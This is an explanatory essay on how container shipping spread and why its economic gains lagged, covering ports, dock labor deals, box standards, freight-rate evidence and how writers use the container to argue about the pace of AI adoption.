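# The Slow Spread of Container Shipping as an Analogy for AI Adoption

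## What did container shipping replace, and what else had to change for it to work?

Container shipping, or containerization, moves freight in standard sealed boxes that pass between ship, train and truck without anyone unpacking them. It began commercially in the United States in 1956 and displaced break-bulk shipping, in which dockworkers loaded and unloaded each crate, bale or barrel separately. It also made it ordinary to send one load by several kinds of transport in a single journey, which is called intermodal transport. Sixty years after the first voyage, the equivalent of more than 300 million 20-foot containers crossed the oceans each year, according to Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006; second edition 2016).

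That book is the standard history. Levinson, an economist and historian, writes that the container has "all the romance of a tin can", and most of his chapters deal with piers, union contracts, technical committees, regulators and customers. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology's use through firms, industries and countries after it first works. A complementary change is a change in equipment, work, rules or organization without which a new technology yields little of its possible gain. Levinson cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt for the point that businesses benefit from an innovation mainly by reorganizing themselves around it.

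### The break-bulk port

Before the container, a port was usually in the middle of its city. Levinson said in a podcast interview, Policy Prompt's *From Shipping Things to Spreading Ideas*, that this was because ships needed many workers at short notice and the factories and shops that received the cargo were close by. London and New York each had about 50,000 dockworkers in the early 1950s. They worked only when there were ships in port, and most lived near the docks because they had to look for work there every morning.

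Before containers, a typical ocean-going ship carried around 200,000 separate items, as Levinson (2017) writes in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*. They reached the dock in hundreds of shipments. Dockworkers took each item off a truck or rail car and put it in a warehouse. When the ship was ready, they brought the items out and stacked them on pallets on the dock. A winch lifted each pallet into the hold, where other workers unloaded it and stowed each item. At the end of the voyage, another set of dockworkers reversed the process. Moving goods across an ocean often cost 15 or even 20 percent of their value, so many things were not worth trading abroad.

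Most of that money was spent in port. Ships were cheap, since a line could buy a war-surplus freighter or tanker for as little as $300,000, and piers cost little too. Wages for longshore gangs (crews of dockworkers) could make up half the total expense of a voyage. Two analysts whom Levinson quotes put the dock's share of sea-transport costs at 60 to 75 percent in 1959.

In 1954 researchers measured the costs more carefully, for a single voyage of the cargo ship *Warrior* from the United States to Germany. Moving the cargo cost $237,577, of which handling at the two ends accounted for 36.8 percent and the sea passage for 11.5 percent. Shipping executives liked to put handling at half or more. Levinson attributes the difference to the wages of German longshoremen, who then earned less than a fifth of what American ones did. Even so, handling cost three times as much as sailing. The researchers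 suggested packing cargo in some way that avoided break-bulk altogether. *Cargo Ship Loading*, a sequel for the National Academy of Sciences, looked for gains within the break-bulk system and found that American ports were performing well below what that system allowed.

Cargo handling was also getting slower. Employers had long abused dockworkers, so unions wrote protections into their contracts that set how many men worked a hatch, where they stood, and how much a sling could lift. Handling a ton of cargo at the Port of New York took 1.9 hours of labor in 1950 and 2.5 hours by 1956. Shipowners had little reason to invest in bigger ships, because as long as men handled cargo by hand, a bigger ship would mostly have spent longer at the pier.

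### Containers before 1956

The idea of putting small items into a large box was old by then, but earlier uses of it had not changed the economics of shipping. In the Policy Prompt interview, Levinson dates the idea to the 1700s at the latest. American and European railroads used versions of the container in the 1920s and 1930s, and a Canadian railroad, the White Pass and Yukon, had a ship that carried small containers north from Vancouver. Seatrain Lines was lifting whole railway boxcars into specially built ships by 1929.

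Levinson explains that every carrier was "concerned about protecting their own businesses". A railroad wanted a container that would make it a little more profit, and a ship line wanted one that suited its ship. "They really were not thinking about the system," he says. The Australian National Maritime Museum (2017) gives a similar account of early efforts at sea, in which companies loaded unwieldy boxes onto traditional cargo ships.

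Levinson's own evidence suggests that narrow self-interest was only one of the things that held back early containers. Some of the containers were poor. The notes to Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) describe a steel rail container of the 1920s that weighed 2,900 pounds and could hold only 10,000 pounds of freight. Price regulation was also a problem, because in 1931 a federal commission stopped American railroads from charging for containers by weight alone. A railroad with broader ambitions would have faced both problems too.

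### McLean and the *Ideal-X*

Malcom McLean was a North Carolina trucker who had built one of the largest trucking companies in the United States. In the early 1950s he worried that traffic jams on the coastal highways were delaying his drivers. He first planned to have trucks drive up ramps and leave their trailers aboard ships. But the wheels would take up room on the ship, so he decided to ship only the trailer bodies, which could also be stacked. Federal rules barred a trucking company from owning ships, and in 1955 McLean sold the truck line and bought a small steamship company, Pan-Atlantic, which he later renamed Sea-Land.

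Levinson doubts the better-known story of how McLean got the idea. In that story, as Cudahy (2006) tells it in *The Containership Revolution*, McLean sat for days at a New York harbor pier in 1937, waiting for longshoremen to load his cotton, and began to wonder why nobody hoisted the whole truck aboard. Levinson told Wang (2016), in *An Interview With Marc Levinson*, that McLean started telling the story only late in life, that no evidence supports it, and that it would mean McLean did nothing about a great insight for more than fifteen years.

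On April 26, 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminum truck bodies onto the deck of the *Ideal-X*, an aging tanker that McLean's engineers had converted. The ship reached Houston five days later, and waiting trucks took the boxes to local factories and warehouses.

The famous number from that voyage is the cost of loading. Boyd's *The Box That Changed Our Lives* (2008), a review of Levinson's book, gives an estimated $5.83 a ton for loose cargo and 16 cents a ton for cargo in containers. *The World in a Box* (Hamlett, 2015), an article for the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, gives $5.86 for the first figure. Either way, the ratio is about 36 to 1. The comparison covers only the work of putting cargo aboard, and leaves out the cost of the boxes, the crane, the altered ship and the work of filling the boxes. When containers began crossing the Atlantic in the mid-1960s,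 the ship line Moore-McCormack reported loading costs in New Jersey of $2.00 to $2.50 a ton for containers and $16 for conventional freight, a ratio of between six and eight to one. The saving on each ton, around $14, was nevertheless more than twice as large as in 1956.

Levinson thinks McLean's real contribution was managerial. McLean saw that the industry's business was "moving cargo, not sailing ships". He also saw that moving cargo more cheaply would require new ports, ships, cranes, storage yards, trucks and customer habits, very few of which he controlled.

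### Cranes and open land

The *Ideal-X* was a stopgap, a tanker with a raised platform over its deck. McLean's next ship, the *Gateway City*, was a wartime freighter that his company had rebuilt to hold containers stacked in racks below deck, with more stacked above. It sailed in October 1957 with 226 containers. It also carried its own gantry cranes, which were expensive but let it call at ports that had none.

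Large-scale container shipping needed cranes on land, with space around them. A break-bulk pier was narrow and had a shed to keep rain off the cargo. Containers don't need a shed, but a container terminal needs acres of paving where trucks can deliver the boxes and cranes can sort them. Manhattan had no such space. Some of its piers dated from the 1870s and 1880s, several were falling into the river, and some had no room for a large truck to turn around.

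The decision lay with New York City and New Jersey, which did not get along. The city owned its piers and meant to keep them. Its commissioner of marine and aviation said in 1946 that the Port Authority, an agency of both New York and New Jersey, had "nothing to do with the Port of New York", and the city later turned down the agency's help in rebuilding. New Jersey was more willing, and its governor announced in December 1955 that a new port would be built on tidal marsh at Elizabeth, next to Newark. The Engines of Our Ingenuity puts the site at 450 acres, with access to rail lines and the New Jersey Turnpike. Officials in Elizabeth protested that the Port Authority had promised not to condemn land without the city's consent. The terminal opened anyway, on August 15, 1962, and Hamlett calls it the world's first all-container port.

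The announcement came almost five months before the *Ideal-X* sailed, when nobody could have known how much container traffic there would be. New Jersey had a well-funded port authority, a marsh to build on, and a tenant, McLean, who wanted to expand, which was much more than most harbors had. New York City meanwhile kept spending on conventional piers. Boyd reports that the days longshoremen worked in Manhattan fell from 1.4 million a year in 1963–64 to 127,000 in 1975–76.

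London had a site for containers downriver at Tilbury, but the Transport and General Workers Union refused to handle them there for twenty-seven months. The union lifted its ban in April 1970, immediately went into a national dock strike, and then accepted containers in London in return for double pay. By then shippers had gone elsewhere. Rotterdam had spent $60 million on a terminal during the dispute. In England, the port that gained most was Felixstowe, a tiny town that ended up with 40 percent of Britain's container traffic, according to The New York Times' *The Container That Changed the World* (2006). Of the 144 wharves working in London at the start of 1967, 70 had closed by the end of 1971.

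### The labor agreements

At Tilbury, the equipment was useless without a labor contract. The same was true wherever work rules fixed the size of a gang. United States Lines found at Port Elizabeth that one gang with one crane could load as much in ten hours as ten gangs could with loose freight. If the line had still had to pay the other nine gangs, it would have saved time but very little money.

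On the American West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), under Harry Bridges, settled early with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association. They signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on October 18, 1960, and it took effect around the start of 1961. In ILWU Local 19's copy of the text, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), the union gives up restrictions on sling loads, gang sizes and the repeated handling of the same cargo, so that employers may "change methods of work" and "utilize labor-saving devices". In return, employers paid into a fund for the existing workforce. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the purpose as protecting the men against the effect of machines on their daily work and job security.

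After buying the right to mechanize, the employers hesitated to pay for machines. By 1963 Bridges was telling them he intended to make machines compulsory. The union filed grievances over the lack of equipment, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches. Neither side had been thinking mainly about containers in 1960. Bridges later admitted that the ILWU "was caught off guard, as were many shipping companies". The port of San Francisco, whose longshoremen had been the agreement's strongest supporters, withered.

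Agreement took longer in New York. The International Longshoremen's Association fought the container through strikes and contract talks, and in January 1963 it and the employers could agree only to let the U.S. Department of Labor study how many men each job needed. The eventual bargain gave employers smaller gangs and gave established longshoremen a guaranteed annual income, whether or not there was work. Yee (2015), reviewing *The Box*, describes the outcome on both coasts similarly, as freedom to innovate in exchange for wage guarantees and retirement provisions. By Levinson's account, both coasts had agreements by the start of 1965, but the New York union kept bargaining. In 1969 it won a rule that only its members could pack and unpack mixed-shipment containers coming from or going to places within fifty miles of the port. The rule covered about a fifth of the port's container traffic.

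Levinson regards these deals as a rare case in American business where employers had to share the gains from automation with the people whose work disappeared.

### Box sizes and corner fittings

Ship lines could choose their own container sizes without asking a union or a city, and three of them chose differently, each for sound reasons. Pan-Atlantic used 35-foot containers because that was the longest size allowed on the highways to its New Jersey base. Matson mostly carried canned pineapple from Hawaii, and it settled on 24 feet because a 35-foot container full of pineapple would have been too heavy for a crane to lift. Grace Line wanted 17-foot containers because of the mountain roads in South America.

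Problems arose when a container had to leave its owner's system of ships, cranes and trucks. Cranes grip containers by steel fittings at the corners. Pan-Atlantic had applied for a patent on its fittings and threatened to sue imitators, so other lines designed their own. Sea-Land's cranes could not lift Grace's containers, and Sea-Land's containers could not ride on Matson's truck chassis. A factory that packed goods in one line's container had to wait for that line's next ship and could send the container only to ports that line served. In his 2017 essay, Levinson calls this diversity "the biggest barrier to the growth of container shipping".

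The lack of standard sizes and fittings held back ports most. A port that bought a crane before the shipping lines had agreed on standards risked several years of public money on one company's design. If that company left, the crane might not be able to lift other companies' boxes. Shipowners had the same worry about the racks in their holds, which fit only one length of box. The lines did not want to replace all their fittings and pay a rival for the license.

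Talks on standard container sizes began in 1958, after the U.S. Navy grew concerned that in a war it might have to rely on incompatible ships and containers. An American Standards Association committee called MH-5 did most of the early work. One of its subcommittees endorsed the lengths that companies were using, including 12, 17, 24 and 35 feet. The committee's chairman, a retired aluminum-company engineer named Herbert Hall, knew little about the economics of containers but favored lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, since two short boxes would fit in the place of one long one. Hall warned that a higher board would reject anything else. The subcommittee dropped the lengths already in use from its list, and the proposals went out for a vote late in 1959. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then took up the question for the rest of the world.

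McLean had no part in these negotiations, but he made the decisive concession on fittings by letting the whole industry use Sea-Land's patents for free. By the start of 1965 there were international agreements on sizes and lifting methods, but only 16 percent of the containers that American ship lines owned that year were a standard length. Sea-Land's 35-foot boxes and Matson's 24-foot boxes made up two thirds. A Matson vice president complained, "There is no magic in mathematical symmetry." ISO was ready to publish its first full draft in 1970. Levinson told Wang that standardization was possibly the most important step, and the argument about cranes supports him, but standards that most owners ignored in 1965 were not enough to start the trade by themselves.

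### Ships and customers

Levinson writes that at the start of 1965 most of the preparations were under way and "only one crucial ingredient was missing: ships." Sea-Land had been converting old freighters since 1957, and Matson had begun service to Hawaii in 1958 and Grace to Venezuela in 1960, but a ship designed for containers was a much larger commitment and was no good for anything else. Its owner needed a suitable crane at both ends of the route, a dock union that would work it, and a reasonable belief that the box sizes would last. Many American shipping executives had none of these in the early 1960s, and the common view among them was that containers would never carry more than a tenth of the country's foreign trade. Company boards and lenders had to decide whether to invest, as did the government in the United States, where it subsidized and directed much of the merchant fleet. They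 began to commit in the second half of the decade. A consultant reported that three medium-size containerships could do the work of six break-bulk ships across the Atlantic for half the capital cost and two thirds of the running cost.

A ship like that makes money only when it is full, and filling it depended on the shippers, as the trade calls the owners of the cargo. They cared about the cost of getting goods from the factory to the buyer, not the cost of loading the ship, and the early container often did little to reduce that total. Levinson gives the example of a wholesaler sending three tons of water pumps from Cleveland to Puerto Rico. A truck took the pumps to Sea-Land's warehouse in Newark, where workers unloaded them and packed them into a container with twenty or more tons of other people's goods. In Puerto Rico, workers unpacked the container, sorted the contents and loaded them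 onto trucks. The goods were still handled piece by piece, but in a warehouse instead of on the pier. The container clearly saved money only when it traveled full from one sender to one receiver.

Manufacturers had to learn to produce and dispatch goods in container-sized loads. Those that did saved money away from the dock. Chas. Bruning, which made office machines near Chicago, dropped its special export packaging and paid a quarter less for insurance. Inland carriers did not always help. When the appliance maker Whirlpool asked the New York Central railroad in 1967 to carry containers of refrigerators from Indiana to the New Jersey docks, the railroad told it to send the refrigerators in boxcars and pack them into containers at the port, so Whirlpool used trucks instead.

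The deeper reorganization was in how firms managed inventory. Break-bulk shipping was so unpredictable that manufacturers had to keep large supplies of parts on hand. With containers, and computers to track them, companies such as Toyota and Honda could have suppliers make parts only as they were needed and deliver them at a set time. Retailers later managed their supply the same way. Unlike the changes negotiated with unions and standards committees, this one required each firm to redesign its own purchasing, warehousing and production. A firm could safely do so only once ships, ports and trucks were reliable enough for it to hold less inventory.

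## How long did the gains take to arrive, and what caused the delay?

Writers who draw lessons from the container often say that its gains took decades to arrive. According to an essay in Colossus, sea freight costs began to fall dramatically around 1980, twenty-four years after the *Ideal-X*'s first container voyage. Levinson puts the full effect on world manufacturing in the mid-1980s, according to the book-review site Danny Reviews.

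Both dates measure a payoff lag, the time between a technology's first practical use and a large, measurable economic gain. The adoption lag, the time between first use and widespread use, was much shorter. The length of either lag also depends on the starting date chosen. The first voyage was in 1956, but regular container service across the Atlantic began only in 1966, and containers could hardly have transformed world trade before then.

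### From one ship to most of the trade

At the start of 1965, container shipping was a small but viable business. Sea-Land took in $94 million in 1964, but by Levinson's account only about 8 percent of the West Coast's general cargo (packaged freight, not oil, ore or grain) moved in containers. Container services between the United States and Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany started in 1966, and military freight made them much less risky. Sea-Land was entitled to carry supplies for American soldiers in West Germany, and according to industry rumor, these made up more than 90 percent of the cargo on its first crossing. Three years later, only two American companies still ran break-bulk ships, which carried cargo outside containers, across the North Atlantic, with a combined three sailings a month.

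The gains came faster still in Vietnam, because one customer owned the cargo and controlled the port. American forces began building up in 1965 in a country with a single deepwater port, and ships were waiting to unload at Saigon. In 1967 the military gave Sea-Land a large contract, as Orszag recounts in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*. The first containership reached Da Nang that August and unloaded 226 containers in fifteen hours. From November another ship brought about 600 containers to a new port at Cam Ranh Bay every two weeks, and the backlog cleared. General Frank Besson later calculated that the armed forces could have saved $882 million between 1965 and 1968 if they had used containers from the start of the buildup.

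The contract also helped start commercial container shipping across the Pacific. The government's payment for westbound cargo covered the whole round trip, so revenue from anything Sea-Land carried home was nearly all profit, and McLean had his ships stop in Japan. The route from Japan to the West Coast had no commercial container service before September 1967, but by the end of 1968 seven companies were competing on it. The boxes Sea-Land landed at Cam Ranh Bay were 35 feet long, so Orszag's claim that the military solved the standards problem by making the 20-foot box the norm is too simple.

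In the building boom that followed, ship lines spent about $10 billion on containerships between 1967 and 1972, according to Colossus, and capacity on the largest international routes grew fourteenfold between 1968 and 1974.

Rua (2014), in *Diffusion of Containerization*, used shipping yearbooks and port authority records to find the year in which each of 145 countries opened its first container port, and the share of general cargo that moved in containers at 684 ports. About half the countries had a container port within twenty years or so of 1956, and almost 90 percent had one by 1983. Rua cites an earlier estimate that freight railways took 79 years to reach half the countries in a similar sample, while cars took 44 and trucks 35. Only the United States and Australia had adopted containers before 1966, so the international spread to half the countries took about eleven years.

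A country needed only one container port to count as an adopter, however. Firms' use of containers rose much more slowly, and it took off only after half the countries had a container port. Rua infers that firms faced a fixed cost of switching, which fell as standards spread, leasing companies began to rent out containers, and forwarders offered to combine small loads. Use was higher in countries with longer railways and in those whose trading partners in the container network were larger and richer.

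Britain and Japan, two big trading economies, adopted containers much faster than the world average. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) measures container tonnage at British and Japanese seaports as a share of the tonnage of goods suited to containers. Britain's share rose from 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973. Japan's rose from 20 percent in 1970 to about 50 percent in 1973 and over 80 percent in the late 1970s. Rua's figures are lower partly because they include late adopters and partly because they count all general cargo. Britain reached 80 percent about seventeen years after the first container voyage, but only seven years after the first transatlantic container service.

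### Why freight rates did not show it

The gain on the docks was immediate. Bernhofen and colleagues cite McKinsey's finding that a dockworker in Britain and Europe handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour at container terminals in 1970–71. Whole ports improved less because much of their cargo was still loose. Bridgman (2021) reports in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* that, after more than a decade of stagnation, tons handled per hour of work in New York and New Jersey rose 38 percent between 1966 and 1970 and 136 percent by 1975.

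The gain is much harder to find in what shippers paid. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, compiled the available price series and concluded that ocean shipping costs, as a share of the value of the goods, were not much lower in the 2000s than in the 1950s. Technology had made shipping cheaper, but increases in other costs, the largest of which was fuel, had offset most of the saving. Hummels found that ocean rates rose between 1974 and 1984, when containers were already common, and that the oil price increases of the 1970s had cancelled the savings from moving more goods in containers.

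Levinson distrusts the data on freight costs because shippers kept their accounts in different currencies and paid hundreds of different rates for different goods. He calls computing an average "an exercise in futility". He thinks the cost of shipping a ton of freight began to fall around 1968 or 1969, kept falling until 1972 or 1973, and then rose with fuel prices until 1976 or 1977. He adds that dockers' pay soared in the 1970s while break-bulk methods hardly improved, so loading a ship by hand would have cost far more in 1976 than in 1966. Even when fuel surcharges peaked, very few shippers seem to have thought of going back to break-bulk. Containers may therefore have saved shippers money even when freight rates stayed flat, though nobody can say how much.

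Official American figures on import freight start only in 1974, too late to show what happened when containers arrived. Bridgman filled the gap with a little-used government survey covering 1965 to 1973. Freight and insurance fell from 10 percent of the value of imports to 6.7 percent over those years, but most of the fall came between 1965 and 1966, before containers carried much of the trade. The share was flat while containers were taking over. Between 1966 and 1970, the goods best suited to containers, such as clothing, had some of the smallest declines in that share.

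Bridgman's series conflicts with the fall in costs that Levinson reports from 1968 to 1972, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. Levinson describes the cost per ton, while Bridgman measures costs as a share of the value of the goods and includes imports by air and land as well as by sea. This difference may also explain why Bridgman finds costs starting to fall in the late 1970s, when Hummels finds ocean rates still rising.

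Port-to-port rates also leave out much of what containers changed, because a shipper who paid the same freight bill as before was getting better service. On the route between Europe and Australia, the journey shortened from 70 days to 34, and insurance on imports fell from 24 pence a ton to 4 pence between 1965 and 1970–71.

### Did trade grow before prices fell?

Trade seems to have responded early to containers, which would be surprising if their gains took decades to arrive. South Korea's seaborne exports doubled between 1969 and 1973, and Japan's exports of television sets rose from 3.5 million in 1968 to 6.2 million in 1971. But both countries were industrializing quickly anyway, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves.

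Bernhofen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of containers on trade. They examined trade between pairs of countries in about 500 product groups from 1962 to 1990, and recorded when both countries in a pair had begun to handle containers at a port or rail terminal. They then compared trade growth between those pairs with growth between pairs in which at least one country did not yet handle containers, controlling for trade agreements and for conditions in each country and product market. Among 22 rich countries, containers were associated with about 168 percent more trade in the first five years and 1,240 percent more after fifteen. A free-trade agreement was associated with about 68 percent more trade over the same fifteen years.

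The most widely circulated figures come from an earlier version of the paper with the same title. In that version, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2013) reported a gain of 320 percent after five years and 790 percent over twenty. The 790 percent figure is the sum of the percentage gains in four successive five-year periods, but growth compounds, so the same estimates would imply a 65-fold increase. The later version has no twenty-year figure.

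Even the revised estimates need careful interpretation. Total world trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, while the estimates are averages over many thousands of product flows that give a tiny flow the same weight as a huge one. Countries also chose when to adopt containers. In the full sample of 157 countries, trade between future adopters was already growing faster before they had containers. The main test found no such earlier difference for the rich countries, but some of the alternative tests did, and Bernhofen and colleagues say that the extra trade can be credited to containers "only with caution".

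They have more confidence in a narrower comparison, based on a German engineers' society's 1968 classification of products by whether they suited containers. Among rich countries that had both adopted containers, trade in the suitable products grew 17.4 percent more than trade in the others over the first five years, with no clear difference in growth after that. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out any benefit that all goods shared, such as better-run ports and railways. The argument that containers caused the difference is that few other influences would favor only the goods suited to them.

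Bridgman concludes that tariff cuts drove the early growth in trade and that containers contributed a decade later. The Kennedy Round, a set of tariff cuts negotiated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, took effect between 1967 and 1972. In the United States the deepest cuts were on manufactured goods, most of which fit in containers. The other study controls for membership of the agreement, but not for how far each country cut its tariff on each product. On Bridgman's figures, tariffs fell by 5.6 percentage points between 1967 and 1973 and freight costs by only 0.3. Between 1973 and 1988, tariffs fell by 3.3 points and freight costs by 2.4. The combined fall was nearly the same in both periods, and in each period American exports grew by about a third relative to the output of goods.

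That explanation fits the timing well, but it rests on one country and uses the cost of shipping imports to explain exports. It also leaves out speed, reliability and theft. The safest reading is that containers produced a modest gain in trade within about five years of both partners adopting them, and that nobody has yet worked out how much of the rest of the early boom came from containers and how much from the tariff cuts. The first gain in trade would then have come by the early 1970s, about fifteen years after the *Ideal-X* sailed, which is half the thirty years in Levinson's account.

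In *The Local Impact of Containerization* (2018), Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua found that American counties near container ports grew an additional 70 percent between 1950 and 2010. They used the depth of each harbor before containers to separate the effect of the technology from other factors that might have led a port to adopt it. Because the figure is a total for sixty years, it doesn't show when the growth happened.

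### Who kept the savings

Suppose sending a shipment from door to door costs $1,000, and loading accounts for 40 percent of that. If containers cut the cost of loading by 97 percent, as the figures for the *Ideal-X* suggest, the $400 becomes $12 and the total falls to $612, a saving of about 39 percent. With the 86 percent cut that Moore-McCormack's later figures imply, the saving is about 34 percent. The 40 percent share is plausible for the time. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 estimate for sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, in which port costs of all kinds made up 48.7 percent of the total and the ocean passage 24.4 percent.

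If a cartel or a regulator fixes the rate by commodity, the shipper still pays $1,000 even though the port is more productive. The carrier keeps the extra $388.

Rates were set in much this way when containers arrived. On international routes, cartels of ship lines, called conferences, fixed a rate for every commodity. On land, the Interstate Commerce Commission had long insisted that each commodity have its own rate. In 1967 the eastern railroads agreed to base their charges on a container's contents, to discourage the use of containers. They also charged ship lines for hauling empty containers.

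The ship lines did not keep the $388 for long. A containership earned a profit only if it was at least three-quarters full, and the building boom had produced far more space than cargo. The lines cut rates to fill their ships, and many independent companies disappeared before trade picked up in 1972. Overcapacity therefore delayed the payoff for investors but sped it up for shippers by undermining the cartels' prices.

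Dockworkers kept a larger share of the gains, and for longer. Bridgman calculated that labor costs per ton in New York and New Jersey would have fallen 58 percent between 1966 and 1975 if employers had passed on the whole gain in productivity. Wages per ton fell 45 percent after inflation, but total labor cost per ton fell only 14 percent because benefits had grown. The largest new benefit was a guaranteed income, which from 1966 paid enrolled longshoremen for at least 1,400 hours a year. Its cost shrank in the late 1970s and 1980s as those men retired, since new workers did not qualify. Labor costs fell further on the Pacific coast over the same nine years, but still by much less than the rise in productivity would predict. Longshoremen benefited early, but freight data do not show these gains because they did not go to shippers.

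Bridgman's explanation covers only labor. Ports were also paying for cranes and land, and ship lines for new fleets, so containers may at first have raised the total cost of shipping. Then the price of crude oil rose by more than 650 percent between 1972 and 1980, just after the lines had bought fast ships that burned a lot of fuel. The average speed of new containerships fell from 25 knots in 1973 to 20 knots in 1984. The oil shock had nothing to do with how quickly people learned to use containers, and without it the fall in freight rates that Levinson sees before 1973 might well have continued.

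Deregulation removed some of the remaining obstacles. Congress began to loosen the rules for railroads in 1976 and went much further for railroads and trucks in 1980. Railroads could now sign long-term contracts, which made it worth investing in railcars that carried containers stacked two high. McLean had tried to persuade the railroads to adopt such cars in 1967. The same cars could take imports inland and bring domestic freight back, so an importer no longer had to pay for an empty return trip.

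The Shipping Act of 1984 then gave shippers more room to negotiate with ship lines. FreightWaves described the act's approach as almost the opposite of the laws that had deregulated airlines, trucks and railroads, and the conferences remained in place. Danny Reviews quotes Levinson's judgment that the savings from these reforms were "extremely large" but impossible to calculate. The reforms cannot have started the fall in costs that Bridgman dates to the late 1970s, but they probably contributed to it.

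No study has measured how much of the delay was organizational, but the dates allow a rough answer. Before 1966, much of the delay was organizational in a broad sense, because ports, unions, standards committees and ship lines had to make changes that depended on one another. From 1966 to the early 1970s, the main trading countries adopted containers quickly and port productivity rose sharply. The gain did not show up in freight rates for another decade, mostly because of bargaining over who would get it, but also because of the price of oil. Slow learning by firms explains little of this later delay.

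Transport regulation explains more of the delay in the last gains to arrive, the savings from smaller inventories. American inventories began to fall relative to sales only in the mid-1980s, as manufacturers adopted just-in-time production. Levinson estimates that by 2014 this reduction was saving businesses roughly $100 billion a year in financing costs. Each firm had to reorganize its own operations, but it also needed railroads and truckers that could commit to a price and a schedule, which was hard under the rules in force before 1980.

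## How do writers use the container to argue about AI?

Writers who expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities mostly cite the history of electricity, with the container as a second example. The two writers who have done the most with the container use it to make other arguments. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, uses it to argue about who will profit from AI, and Sangeet Paul Choudary, a business strategist, uses it to argue about how AI will change the way firms work together.

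### The argument for a lag

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A technology that can change many kinds of work pays in full only after complementary changes in equipment, organization, skills and rules.
2. Those changes are slow, because many parties have to agree to them and pay for them.
3. AI needs changes of this kind.
4. So AI's economic effects will trail its capability.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson defend a version of this argument, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Neither Neumann nor Choudary commits to all of it.

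Writers usually take their historical support from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which the economic historian Paul David published in 1990, when economists could not explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

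In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. When owners first switched to electricity, they often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, so little else changed. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. An owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up a lighter single-story building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that meant giving up a factory that still ran, so many owners waited. David found that growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

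Electrification supports the first premise better than the second. A factory owner could rebuild without the consent of a rival, a union in another city or an international committee, and the main obstacle was the old building. The container is better evidence that agreement among many parties takes time, but weaker evidence for a very long lag, because the main trading countries adopted containers quickly once regular transatlantic service began.

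Tim Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, gives the container and the dynamo a chapter each in *Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy* (2017). He writes of the dynamo that a revolutionary technology changes everything, and that changing everything takes time. For the container, specific other things had to change, such as a marsh in New Jersey, a contract on the West Coast, and a set of corner fittings. Anyone who predicts a lag for AI should be able to list what else would have to change and who would have to act on each item. Without such a list, the third premise is only a guess based on AI's resemblance to the container.

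In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Researchers improve AI methods (invention), companies build products from them (innovation), people and firms decide to use the products (adoption), and use then spreads through society (diffusion), which may require firms, laws and habits to change. Different things limit the speed of each stage. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect users and regulators to move slowly even when a product performs well in tests. They put the large economic effects decades away. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue from David's history of factory electrification rather than from the container, but the container fits their stages well enough. The box was an old invention by 1956. McLean's innovation was a working service, and diffusion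 included Toyota redesigning its supply of parts.

They have since said when their argument would stop applying. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, and that an AI that could do so would not be normal if it came soon. So the disagreement is largely about the third premise. Containers required people to negotiate with longshoremen and redesign ports. If an AI system could do much of the reorganizing that its own use required, the history of either technology would be a poor guide to how fast the change would happen.

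Some writers describe how slowly earlier technologies spread but don't conclude that AI will spread slowly too. The newsletter onlydeadfish, in *Containers, cascading coordination, and how technology scales*, compares the container with the telephone. Bell first promoted the telephone as a way to listen to concerts and lectures from home. Even after the first exchange opened in Connecticut in 1878, subscribers leased telephones in pairs to connect one place with another. Home use grew only when rural communities pooled their money for local exchanges, almost twenty years after the invention, and telephones took about another decade to change social life in American cities. Yet onlydeadfish thinks AI is "moving far quicker than the telephone", so it accepts the history of slow spread but only a small part of the comparison with AI.

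Most of these writers depend on Levinson's history, but Levinson seems not to have compared containers with AI. Levinson's remarks about logistics software in a 2025 podcast interview concern the tools that the freight business uses, not how AI will spread.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a useful technology might at first seem to make an economy less productive. A firm that adopts such a technology spends heavily on redesigning jobs, retraining staff and rewriting procedures. Economists call these intangible assets, and accountants and statisticians mostly don't record them as investment.

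A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganize the business around a new machine. Output drops to 90 units but the firm still employs 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers have produced a better way of running the firm, but nobody counts it. A few years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and the reorganized firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity is now 22 percent above its low point, which is also misleading because some of the gain is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it began, roughly in the shape of a J.

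The theory therefore contains two claims. One is that reorganization delays the gain, which is the lag argument's first premise. The other is that the official figures exaggerate the delay because they leave out what firms are building in the meantime. People who cite the J-curve for AI often treat these claims as one, but their consequences differ. If most of the dip is measurement error, the economy is doing better than it looks.

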